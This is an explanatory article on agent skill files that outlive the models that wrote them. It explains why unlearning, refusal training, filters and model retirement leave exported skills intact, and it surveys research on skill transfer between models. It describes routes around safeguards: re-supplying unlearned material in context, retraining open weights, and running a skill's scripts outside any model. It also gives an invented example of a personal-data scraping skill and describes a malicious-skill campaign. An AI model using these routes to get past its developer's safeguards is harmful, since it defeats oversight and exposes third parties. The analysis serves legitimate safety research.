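# Agent skills that outlive the model that wrote them, and why later safety updates do not reach them

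## What is an agent skill, and how can it outlast the model that wrote it?

An agent skill is a reusable procedure that an AI agent can load and follow, stored in ordinary files outside the model. An agent here means a large language model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, and using a browser. A typical skill is a folder containing a file of instructions named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference documents.

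Both people and models write skills. Either way, the skill's folder is separate from the model, so it stays on disk when the provider retrains that model, adds safeguards to it or withdraws it from service. This is usually convenient, because users can keep a good procedure for closing the monthly accounts when a vendor releases a new model. It matters for safety when the provider has since decided that its models should refuse to carry out the procedure.

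### Weights and context

A language model's weights and context shape what it does with a request. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next until the developer trains the model again. The context is the text the model receives when it runs, such as standing instructions, the user's message, the results of earlier steps and any attached documents. Each new session starts with a new context, so whatever the model worked out in the previous one is lost unless a person or a program saved it. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still starts from nothing on the next one.

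A skill stores a procedure in a file that is loaded into the model's context when needed, without changing the model's weights. Researchers also use the word "skill" for things that do live in weights. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers and found at least six meanings of the word, including an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained to give a model some ability. In Li's comparison, an adapter runs only on a compatible base model and needs more training to change, whereas anyone can edit a SKILL.md package without retraining and use it with different underlying models. Only external skills like these packages can move from one model to another unchanged.

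### Inside a skill folder

Agent Skills' public *Specification* defines a skill as a directory containing at least a SKILL.md file. That file opens with a short block of labelled fields, of which only two are required: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), in any structure the author chooses. Optional subfolders hold executable code (`scripts/`), further documentation (`references/`), and templates, images or data (`assets/`).

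An author can also add a licence, a compatibility note and any other metadata, but does not have to record which model wrote the skill. The compatibility note can name the product the skill is intended for, but most skills do not need this note. Someone who opens a typical skill folder a year later may therefore be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

An agent loads skills in stages because it may have hundreds installed and its context has limited room. At startup it loads only each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if the task requires them. The designers call this progressive disclosure.

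Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, illustrates the process with a skill for handling PDF files. The context begins with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the list of installed skills and the user's message. Anthropic's model Claude then runs a command that reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md. Because the task is to fill in a form, Claude also reads a second file, forms.md, before starting work. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. Claude can run this script without loading its code into context, so a model can execute part of a skill that it has never read.

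The folder holds only part of what the procedure needs. In *Build once, run on any agent*, a guide on GitHub's blog, Griffiths (2026) points out that the files are reusable, but tools and permissions are specific to the host, the agent program that loads the files. A skill that depends on a web browser will not work in an agent that has none.

### What separates a skill from a saved prompt

The *SoK* survey offers a formal definition. A skill is a set of four parts, written S = (C, π, T, R). Filling in a PDF form will do as an illustration:

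- **C, the applicability condition**, is a test of whether the skill suits the present situation and goal. Here it is satisfied when the user has a PDF form and wants it completed.
- **π, the policy**, determines what to do next, given what the agent has seen and done so far. It can consist of written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture, and one of its steps can be a call to another skill.
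- **T, the termination condition**, is a test of whether the procedure has finished, successfully or otherwise: every required field has a value, or the file turns out to be unreadable.
- **R, the interface**, is the name, inputs and outputs through which an agent or another program calls the skill.

Jiang and colleagues justify the list by removing each part in turn. Without C, the skill cannot be selected automatically for the right job. Without π, only a label remains. Without T, the caller cannot determine when to resume, and without R, no program can call the skill. The same test distinguishes skills from related concepts. A tool, such as a web search, is a single operation with no decisions inside it. A plan serves only one task. Episodic memory records what happened rather than how to do something, and a prompt template is fixed text with no conditions for starting or stopping.

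Real skill folders fit the definition loosely. The description field serves as C, the body supplies π, and the name covers some of R, but a skill file can be valid without a stopping rule (T). The survey's definition partly allows for this, since the surrounding agent program may supply C and T. Even so, a SKILL.md with two lines of general advice would meet the specification but be hard to distinguish from a prompt template.

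### Where skills come from

The simplest way to create a skill is for someone who knows the job to write down the steps, so that a person can answer for it. People often do this after repeatedly pasting the same instructions into a chat, which is when Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* suggests making one. Jones's *Agent Skills*, an October 2026 post for the foundation that now hosts the standard, describes a company, Brainlabs, where employees submit skills through a shared workspace and other people review them before they reach anyone's agent.

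A model can also write the skill on request. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reported that by December 2025 users could describe the skill they wanted and have Claude help set it up. Anthropic had recommended a variant at launch, in which the user works through a task with Claude and then asks it to record what succeeded and what commonly went wrong as a skill. In both cases, the model writes most of the procedure for a purpose the user has chosen.

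In the most automated method, software extracts skills from records of an agent's own successful runs. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes one such process. The extraction program keeps only harmless runs that succeeded without errors, removes failed and repeated operations, and cuts the rest into overlapping sequences of two to five actions. It replaces task-specific details with general placeholders. A model then receives this redacted record, without the original request or the final answer, and writes a title, a sentence on when the procedure applies, two to six steps and a check that the procedure worked. After a review, the skill is saved in a Markdown file. When a new request arrives, a search picks the three files closest in meaning and adds them to the agent's context. The redaction makes the procedure general but also removes what the original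 user was trying to do.

Skills that models write for themselves do not always help. The *SoK* survey cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while self-generated ones lowered them by 1.3. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to verification, since self-written skills have done well where software can check that a procedure works before storing it.

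The *author model* is the model that wrote a skill or whose work someone distilled into one. The *executing model* is whichever model later loads the skill and acts on it. They may be the same model, but the skill format doesn't require them to be.

### From a Minecraft library to a common standard

The best-known early skill library comes from *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft and had it write a small program for each new task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The system ran the program, returned any errors to GPT-4 for another attempt, and used a second instance of GPT-4 to judge whether the task was done. If it was, the system saved the program in the library with a description of what it did. For each later task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs. *Voyager* used GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API and never changed the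 model's weights, so everything the agent learned was stored in the library.

They also gave the library to a different agent program, AutoGPT. On four unfamiliar tasks with three attempts each, AutoGPT succeeded in none of the twelve attempts without the library and in four of twelve with it. This is evidence that skills can move between agents, but both programs used GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether skills can move between models.

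Anthropic launched Agent Skills for its own products on October 16, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills within weeks and wrote loaders for other coding agents, including Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. On October 22, 2026, it transferred the name, code repositories and web domain to the Agentic AI Foundation, along with a proposed roadmap that includes security guidance. Anthropic had co-founded the foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, with Block and OpenAI. Research also grew quickly, and Li's set of papers has 2 from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

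By the time of the transfer, more than 70 agent platforms supported the standard, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones traces both counts to seven months of data from a single registry, skills.sh. A registry is a site that hosts or indexes skills for others to install, so the figures leave out private libraries and files that people share directly. Installation counts also don't show whether anyone used the skills.

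Skills were appealing partly because they last. Jones describes a team's skill library as an investment that should keep its value when the team changes its tools. Jones's example is Block, where engineers share hundreds of skills and use them with Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp as they prefer. A company that works like this already expects its skills to outlast its choice of agent, and replacing one model with another is a smaller change.

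### Harmful skills and malicious skills

Security research on skills has dealt mostly with *malicious skills*, which are built to attack the person who installs them. The *SoK* survey describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent framework. Attackers had copied popular skills under nearly identical names, and the copies delivered software that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

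*HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, defines a *harmful skill* as one whose intended use breaks established AI usage policies. Such a skill does what its description says. The user is the wrongdoer, and the victims are third parties, such as people whose personal data the agent scrapes or the targets of a fraud. The researchers merged Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies into 21 categories. Fourteen cover prohibited activities, including cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. The other seven cover fields such as medical and financial advice, where a skill counts as harmful if it provides for neither human review nor a notice that AI produced the advice.

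A model scored 98,440 skills from two registries and classed 4.93% as harmful, including 962 for privacy violations. These numbers are rough, because about a quarter of the skills above the scoring threshold in a hand-labelled sample were not harmful.

The distinction affects which defences make sense. Someone who discovers a malicious skill on their own machine will welcome a warning because they want it gone, but someone who chose a harmful skill on purpose wants to keep it and may have a spare copy. What follows is mainly about harmful skills.

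### A running example

The following case is invented. In February an employee of a small marketing firm asks model A, a commercial model, to write a skill that collects contact details in bulk from public profiles. The provider's usage policy forbids this, but the safeguards of the time do not catch it. Model A produces a folder called `profile-contacts`, containing a page of instructions and a script that puts names, email addresses and phone numbers into a spreadsheet.

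The employee keeps the folder on a laptop, adds it to the team's shared repository and uploads it to a public registry. A mirror site, which automatically copies what the registry hosts, adds the folder the same week. At least three different parties now control the four copies.

In June the provider introduces new safeguards, and its models begin to refuse bulk collection of personal details. Model A would now refuse an employee's request for the same skill. In December the provider retires model A. Nobody has changed or deleted the four copies of the skill. In January a new colleague downloads the team repository, and an agent running on model B lists `profile-contacts` among its available skills.

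Whether a safeguard can change or delete any of the copies of that folder is a separate question from whether it can stop model B, or any other model that loads a copy, from carrying out the steps. The June update left all four copies unchanged, but model B may still refuse to use them if it comes from the same provider.

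## Why do unlearning, refusal updates and retirement not reach an exported skill?

In June, model A's provider introduced its new safeguards by changing the model's weights and perhaps some software on the company's servers. Neither was connected to the four saved copies of `profile-contacts`. Some notation makes this precise and shows where a safeguard can still have an effect.

### Weights, request and skill as separate inputs

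Researchers describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action the agent might take next. It can be written as

π_θ(a | x, k)

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the request and whatever the agent has seen so far, and k for the loaded skill. The whole expression is the probability that the agent takes action a.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses this notation to describe an experiment in which each agent handled the same request twice, once with no skill, π_θ(· | x), and once with skills retrieved for that request, π_θ(· | x, k_x). Both runs used the same weights, tools and system prompt. Adding harmless skills raised the *unsafe action rate* by 10.3 percentage points on average. This rate is the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent breaks a safety rule at least once. A skill can therefore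 change an agent's behaviour without changing θ.

A safety update replaces the model's weights θ with θ′ and leaves the skill k alone, so the behaviour moves from π_θ(· | x, k) to π_θ′(· | x, k). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error, and no step changes k. The skill depended on model A's weights when model A wrote it, but its text has been fixed since the employee saved it. Retraining model A therefore changes the skills it would write later and leaves the saved one as it was.

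The update may still matter a great deal. If θ′ makes refusal very likely whenever k describes bulk collection of personal details, the file is intact but useless on that model. On another company's model, with weights φ, the behaviour is π_φ(· | x, k), which contains neither θ nor θ′. A skill written by one company's model can still be useful on another's. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by GPT-5.4 improved the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

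The formula does not cover filters and account rules, which act on the traffic to and from a model and leave its weights unchanged. It also does not cover a skill's scripts when they run without a model. The scripts are ordinary programs, so the new colleague could run the one in `profile-contacts` from a command line, and no model's weights would affect the result.

### Safeguards that change the weights

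Refusal training gives a model examples of requests to decline until declining becomes the likely response. If model B comes from the same provider as model A, it may decline when the colleague asks for the contact details or when it reads SKILL.md. It may also fail to detect the problem, because the folder breaks the job into ordinary steps such as opening a page and copying a field. If model B comes from another company, the result depends on that company's training and on whether its policy forbids the task.

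Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case. The developer can release a new version that refuses more, but users decide which version to run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back every existing copy of published weights, and notes that a modest amount of further training has consistently undone the protections developers build into such models.

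Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because it is meant to remove the relevant knowledge or ability, not just make the model decline to use it. The developer picks a *forget set* of material to remove and adjusts the weights until the model does badly on it, while trying to preserve performance on everything else. It is hard to choose a forget set for `profile-contacts`, because the skill relies on reading web pages, recognising email addresses and filling in spreadsheets, all of which model B needs for legitimate office work. Unlearning suits narrower subjects, such as hazardous virology. Even there, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) found that no after-the-fact method it tested could remove a capability while also withstanding tampering and sparing neighbouring abilities.

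A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data before training starts. Model A had finished training before anyone wrote `profile-contacts`, so a cleaner dataset could affect only its successors, and the developer would have to decide in advance which topics to remove.

### Safeguards around the model

A provider-side filter checks what users send to a model and what the model returns. A hosted model must receive SKILL.md to follow it, so the skill's text passes through the provider's servers, where a filter can block it even if the model would have complied. The filter cannot inspect a script if the agent runs it on the user's machine without loading its code into context. It also has no effect on models that people run on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that monitors and filters are safeguards for deployments in which the developer keeps the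 weights.

An account ban changes who may use a service. If the provider had closed the employee's account in June, the ban might have removed any copy of the skill uploaded to that account, but the four copies in the example are elsewhere. The colleague who finds the folder in January has a separate account in good standing.

Retirement changes which models a service offers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and requests to a retired model fail. Its dates apply to platforms Anthropic operates, so a partner's platform may follow a different timetable. OpenAI has three stages (active, deprecated and shutdown), and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Both companies' definitions cover the model's availability and don't mention the prompts, skills or other files that customers made with the model and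 kept.

When providers discuss customers' own work in retirement notices, they do so to help keep it running. Anthropic warns that applications may need occasional updates and recommends a replacement for each model. After a trial in which it interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, Anthropic also published guidance for users moving between models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for a whole product, Agent Builder, and linked to instructions for continuing the work in two other products.

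Companies that resell or connect to these models give more specific instructions. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, tells customers to change the model's ID in their code and review their system prompts, which may need adjusting because the newer model follows instructions more precisely. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. To fix this, users had to select a supported model and could leave the rest of the workflow unchanged. This is good advice for a customer with a lawful procedure, but it would work just as well for `profile-contacts` if the replacement model follows the skill's instructions.

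The table shows how far each safeguard gets with a saved skill.

| Safeguard | What it changes | The saved file | The provider's current models | Another company's model | An open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights: how readily the model declines | Unchanged | May decline the request or the skill | No effect | No effect on copies already downloaded; users can undo it in newer ones |
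| Unlearning | Weights: what the model knows or can do | Unchanged | May still use knowledge that the skill supplies, though some methods impair this | No effect | No effect on copies already downloaded; fragile in newer ones |
| Removing hazardous training data | Weights of models trained later | Unchanged | Those models lack the knowledge but can use it when a skill supplies it | No effect | No effect on older models; later ones resist retraining but can still use supplied text |
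| Provider-side filters | Traffic to and from the model | Unchanged | Can block the skill's text or the model's output, but not a script run locally | No effect | No effect |
| Account ban | Who may use the service | Unchanged, except perhaps a copy stored in the account | Stops the banned user only | No effect | No effect |
| Retirement | Which models are on offer | Unchanged | The old model stops; its replacement can load the skill | No effect | No effect on downloaded copies |

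### The UnUnlearning argument

Of the three, unlearning comes closest to guaranteeing that a model cannot carry out a procedure, whatever anyone loads into it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning cannot guarantee this.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two uses of unlearning. It began as a privacy measure. A person asks a company to remove their record, and the company produces a model that no longer reflects it. In *exact* unlearning, the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the record. Developers later used unlearning to remove abilities they did not want a model to have, which Shumailov and colleagues call content regulation. The two uses have different tests of success. A model can summarise a record that the person later pastes into a chat without harming anyone's privacy, but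 content regulation has failed if a user pastes in the missing part of a weapons recipe and the model completes the work.

Let M be the original model, X̂ the forbidden material and M̂ the model after unlearning. The claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

The unlearned model behaves much like the original once the prompt contains the removed material. This happens because of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task or concept from a description without any change to its weights. A skill can easily include such a description. If skill k contains what the update removed, the updated policy π_θ′(· | x, k) can come close to the old policy π_θ(· | x).

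Shumailov and colleagues give an example with animals. Suppose a model understands animals through simpler concepts. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. The developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept completely. If a user then explains that there is a kind of cat that is big and striped, the model can discuss tigers again. The developer could prevent this only by also removing "big" or "striped", but then the model would lose the concept of a zebra. They see the same conflict in chemistry, where a developer wants a model that can help with school essays but not with bombs.

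Removing material from training does not limit what a model can do with material it receives later, so a more accurate unlearning method would not help. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the forbidden material. A model that had never encountered tigers would still understand the user's description of a tiger, because it would have learned about cats and stripes from other data.

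Shumailov and colleagues make a conceptual argument and ran no experiment to measure how often it holds. The argument requires a model that learns well from context, and they accept that a description alone is not always enough. A one-line definition will not turn a weak model into a competent virologist. A skill is more likely to work than a definition because it can contain the steps in order, reference documents and working code. The case of `profile-contacts` hardly depends on this argument, because that skill uses only abilities that no developer would remove.

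Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They expect filters to be imperfect, partly because the same question can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They also consider explicitly teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits. This requires the developer to foresee harmful uses and the model to recognise the forbidden subject, which is hard to reconcile with having erased the model's knowledge of it.

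### What unlearned models do when they get the text back

The formula predicts that an unlearned model will use the missing material once it is in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* and found that existing unlearning methods often break the model's ability to do so.

The researchers used TOFU, a standard benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whose details no model could have seen before. They first trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on the data about all the authors. They then used six unlearning methods to try to remove 5% of the data, called the forget set, and tested the models on it in two ways. In the direct test, the model received only the question. In the contextual test, the prompt also contained the correct answer, so the model only had to read it and reply. Another language model graded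 the answers from 0 to 1.

Ideally, unlearning would produce a low direct score and a high contextual one. Instead, all six methods lowered contextual performance on Gemma, by between 15.5% and 100%, and five of the six lowered it on Qwen, by between 13.4% and 100%. The most thorough method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on the forget set. It brought the direct score to 0.00 on both models, but the contextual score also fell, to 0.00 on Gemma and 0.05 on Qwen. UNDIAL, a gentler method, kept contextual scores of 0.82 and 0.97 but left direct scores of nearly 0.4. One prompt stated that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, then asked where she grew up. A model treated with a third method, NPO, answered Tokyo, and the RMU model produced a string of repeated fragments.

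Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because people have good reasons to give a model protected text, such as their own records. Their repair adds a term to the training objective. It penalises the unlearned model for departing from the original model's answers when the question arrives with its supporting text:

KL( p_w(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c) )

Here q is the question, c is the supplied text, p_w is the model during unlearning and p_orig is a frozen copy of the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The term keeps the model close to its old behaviour only when c is present, so the model can still forget when c is absent.

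Adding it to three of the methods raised the average contextual score from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen, while general performance barely fell. Forgetting weakened slightly in some cases, with the direct score for NPO rising by 0.06 on both models.

These results show that changing a model's weights can stop it from using text in its context, which the UnUnlearning formula does not allow for. But the models that failed to use the text mostly did so because they could no longer read normally about the subject, not because they refused, and a company with paying customers has reason to fix that. It could restore normal reading for personal records but not for hazardous subjects, though Peng and colleagues worked only with benign material, so their experiments do not show how well such a split would work. They also tested short facts on models of at most 8 billion parameters,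 so the results may not hold for a multi-step procedure on a current commercial model. Damaged reading also does not stop a model from running a skill's script without opening it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a possible reason for the damage. It argues mathematically that current methods mostly suppress what a model outputs, while its internal representations keep the knowledge. Such suppression could easily block a subject whether the facts come from the weights or from the prompt. If so, cleaner removal would do less of this damage, and the UnUnlearning argument would get stronger as unlearning improved.

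### Models that never learned the material

The clearest case is a model that was never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out documents about biological threats using a list of keywords, followed in some versions by a trained classifier. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

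Filtering the training data worked well as a defence of the weights. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the missing subject and performed normally on others. They resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what protections added after training had withstood.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge on their own, but when given the abstracts they performed well, as did the unfiltered model. Shumailov and colleagues predicted this result for a perfectly unlearned model, although the test measured reading comprehension, not the ability to carry out a procedure.

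One defence, *circuit-breaking*, did interfere with the reading. It trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, and filtered models with this addition resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. Circuit-breaking can therefore affect whether a model can act on a file, but it doesn't change the file. It protects only models trained this way, and only on subjects the developer chose beforehand. None of the defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

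O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for models that lack hazardous knowledge but can use it when given the text. A provider could keep that knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vetted biologists. This scheme depends on the provider controlling who has the text, and the provider does not control who has an exported skill.

Newer designs may bring the same property to unlearning after training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store knowledge of a chosen subject in a part of the network, called a sink, that can be switched off. With the Harry Potter sink off, a model scored the same on tests of that knowledge as a model retrained without it. When given an opening line about Mr. Dursley of Privet Drive, it continued with a passage about a city council. The UnUnlearning argument implies that such a model should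 still be able to follow a text about Hogwarts if given one.

### When the agent's operator holds the store

Knowledge is easier to delete when it is stored outside the weights and one party controls the store. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps much of its factual knowledge in an external memory. Removing the relevant entries was enough for the model to pass TOFU's test of forgetting, with no loss of general performance. An operator who held every copy of a skill library could remove skills in the same way.

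Most agents have knowledge in both their weights and their stored memory. If a company removes a fact only from the weights, the agent can retrieve it from memory, and if the company clears only the memory, the model can regenerate the fact and save it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem *backflow* in *Agentic Unlearning*. Their remedy first blocks and deletes the stored records, along with any summaries that depend only on them, and then retrains the weights. They tested it on a medical model with 100 exam questions to be forgotten. The untreated model answered 89% correctly. Clearing only the memory lowered this to 86%, changing only the weights to 74%, and doing both to 73%. Doing both also gave the best result on a privacy test of whether an outsider could tell that the questions had been in the training data.

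In that experiment, the weights held most of what the researchers wanted to remove. A skill's procedure is in its file, so deleting the file matters more than changing the weights. The remedy also requires a record of what the system derived from each source, and Wang and colleagues say their record may miss information that passes between agents.

The evidence on backflow is mixed. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B and scored its answers about the forgotten facts by word overlap with the correct answers. The average score rose from 19.9% to 26.5% when they attached a memory store, and they concluded that the memory had restored access to the facts. But they also report that the store contained no record of the forgotten authors. Scores on the facts the model was supposed to keep rose too, so the memory may simply have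 improved its answers in general.

Deleting information from an agent's memory is unreliable. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something, spread across 50 long simulated conversations. None fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. When they failed, either simple questioning could still extract the information or the system had deleted far more than the user asked.

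Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply the same concern to skills in *OBLIVION*. They call preventing a deployed agent from rebuilding a skill that its operator has withdrawn *operational skill unlearning*, and they distinguish it from changing a model's weights to make it forget. In their tests, agents could reconstruct a withdrawn skill from traces of it in transcripts, memory entries and cached files. If the marketing firm deleted `profile-contacts` from the team repository after a few weeks of use, its agents might still have most of the procedure in their notes.

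## Does a skill written by one model still work in another?

Whether `profile-contacts` survives matters only if model B can use it. In most published tests, a skill made with one model helps a second model, but less than a skill made for the second model would. In a sizeable minority of cases, the transferred skill makes the second model perform worse than it does with no skill.

### How researchers test transfer

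Researchers let one model work through practice tasks and build a skill library from the results. They freeze the library so that nobody can adjust it to suit a new model, then give it to a different model and measure how often that model succeeds on fresh tasks.

Let S_B(k) be the success rate of model B with library k. Write k_A for the library made with model A, k_B for one made with model B, and ∅ for no library. Two differences matter:

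transfer gain = S_B(k_A) − S_B(∅)

cost of borrowing = S_B(k_B) − S_B(k_A)

A positive transfer gain means the borrowed library helps, while a positive cost of borrowing means B would have done better with its own library. Most studies measure only the transfer gain.

Freezing the library also separates learning from the effect of extra attempts. An agent that keeps revising its skills while it works gets more attempts at the task, so its success rate may rise for that reason alone. *SEAR* (2026), a robotics study of seven leading models, used matched controls to separate the two, and got mixed results on whether the agents had learned anything and whether what they learned helped on other tasks.

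### Libraries that transferred

Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) report one large gain in their paper *SKILL-DISCO*. They collected GPT-4o's successful runs on 200 practice tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Their software looked for patterns of action that recurred across the runs. In a typical pattern, the agent goes to each place in turn, opens it if it is closed, and takes the object once it appears. The software turned the patterns into five Python functions and kept only those that worked on held-out tasks.

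The researchers then gave the five functions, unmodified, to GPT-4o and five other models. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, rose from 54.5% to 98.5% on 134 new tasks. That is higher than GPT-4o's 96.3% without the functions, although GPT-4o reached 99.3% with them. GPT-5-chat, from a later generation than GPT-4o, rose from 91.0% to 98.5%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an older model's skills in a newer successor.

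Gains were smaller on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 21.2% to 23.9%, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve. ALFWorld offers a short list of actions with predictable results, so a few functions can handle most of what its tasks require. On average, one function call replaced 5.6 single actions on ALFWorld and 2.8 on WebArena.

Guo and colleagues did not build libraries with the other models, so their results don't show how much worse a borrowed library performs than one made for the model using it. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoMoSkill*. They made separate libraries for Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-4B and Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks (household chores, question answering and spreadsheets), then tried each library on the other two models. In all 18 transfers, the borrowed library beat having no skill but did worse than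 the library made for the executing model. On average, a borrowed library added about 17 percentage points, while one made for the executing model added about 23.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text of every library in that experiment. The libraries differ in which model's failures they were written to correct, so the six-point difference reflects how well a skill fits a model's particular weaknesses, not how well one model understands another's writing. The fit was worst on the household tasks when Qwen3.5-4B used the library made for Opus, scoring 64.9% compared with 88.1% with its own. Opus solves four in five of these tasks unaided, so its failures probably included few of the elementary mistakes that a small model makes, and its library contained little that would help correct them.

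*SkillCommit*, mentioned earlier for its transfer from GPT-5.4 to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, also tested that model with skills written by Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model in the same family. Across four reasoning tasks, *SkillCommit* reports an average gain of 20.8 points with GPT-5.4's skills and 26.3 with Qwen3.6-35B's. A shared family may help, but the study does not report how much scores vary between runs, and on one task, applying basketball's salary-cap rules, the model scored 60% with either set of skills.

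The broadest test gives a less flattering picture. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, had six models each produce skills for four benchmarks and ran every skill on the other five models, which makes 120 pairings. They had first checked each skill on the model it came from, using the measure

net effect = (repairs − regressions) / number of tasks

A repair is a task that the model fails without the skill and passes with it, and a regression is the reverse. Any skill that fell short of a threshold was replaced with an empty one.

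In 70% of the pairings, a skill written by one model did no overall harm to another model's score, and in 42% of all pairings it added more than 5 points. It lowered the score in 30%. The 70% figure is generous because an empty skill counts as harmless. Skills are checked only on the source model, and a skill that fixes that model's mistakes can make another model fail at tasks it previously got right. The strongest models did not write the most portable skills. On the household tasks, the best author on average was Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the smaller models.

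Skills also transfer between models that control robots. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated robot with skills built by each of four other models. The skills raised its first-attempt success rate from 12% to between 42% and 66%, depending on which model built them. On a real robot arm, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 4 of 30 trials alone and 21 of 30 with skills from GPT-6 Astra.

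These large effects come from small tests. The simulated trials included the starting arrangement that the source models had used to build the skills, and there was no library made by Kimi K3 for comparison. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for the physical world, notes that reports in this field rarely state the variance of their results or the error rate of the method used to judge success.

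The table gives a selection of the results, as percentages of tasks completed.

| Study | Library from | Executing model | Test | No skill | Borrowed library | Own library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks | 54.5 | 98.5 | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-5-chat | Websites | 32.5 | 37.0 | Not tested |
| Feng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B | Household tasks | 32.1 | 64.9 | 88.1 |
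| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Household tasks | 80.6 | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Spreadsheets | 56.8 | 69.3 | 80.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Real robot, easy tasks | 13.3 | 70.0 | Not tested |

### Why a skill that suits a strong model can fail in a weak one

Software built most of the libraries above and checked them against recorded runs. The skills that people download are often looser documents, and *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak models handle these badly. The study took public skills, including Anthropic's skill for Excel files, that improved the results of a strong model such as GPT-5.4, and gave the same files to weaker models. In six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. GPT-5.4-mini's pass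 rate on spreadsheet tasks fell from 48.0% to 39.5%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 59.0% to 67.5%.

They attribute this to the strong model filling in steps that the skill leaves out. Before finishing one spreadsheet task, the weak model checked that the workbook recalculated without errors, but it never reopened the file to see whether the edited cells were right. A strong model inspects its edits without being told to, so an author who tests a skill only on strong models has no reason to include that step.

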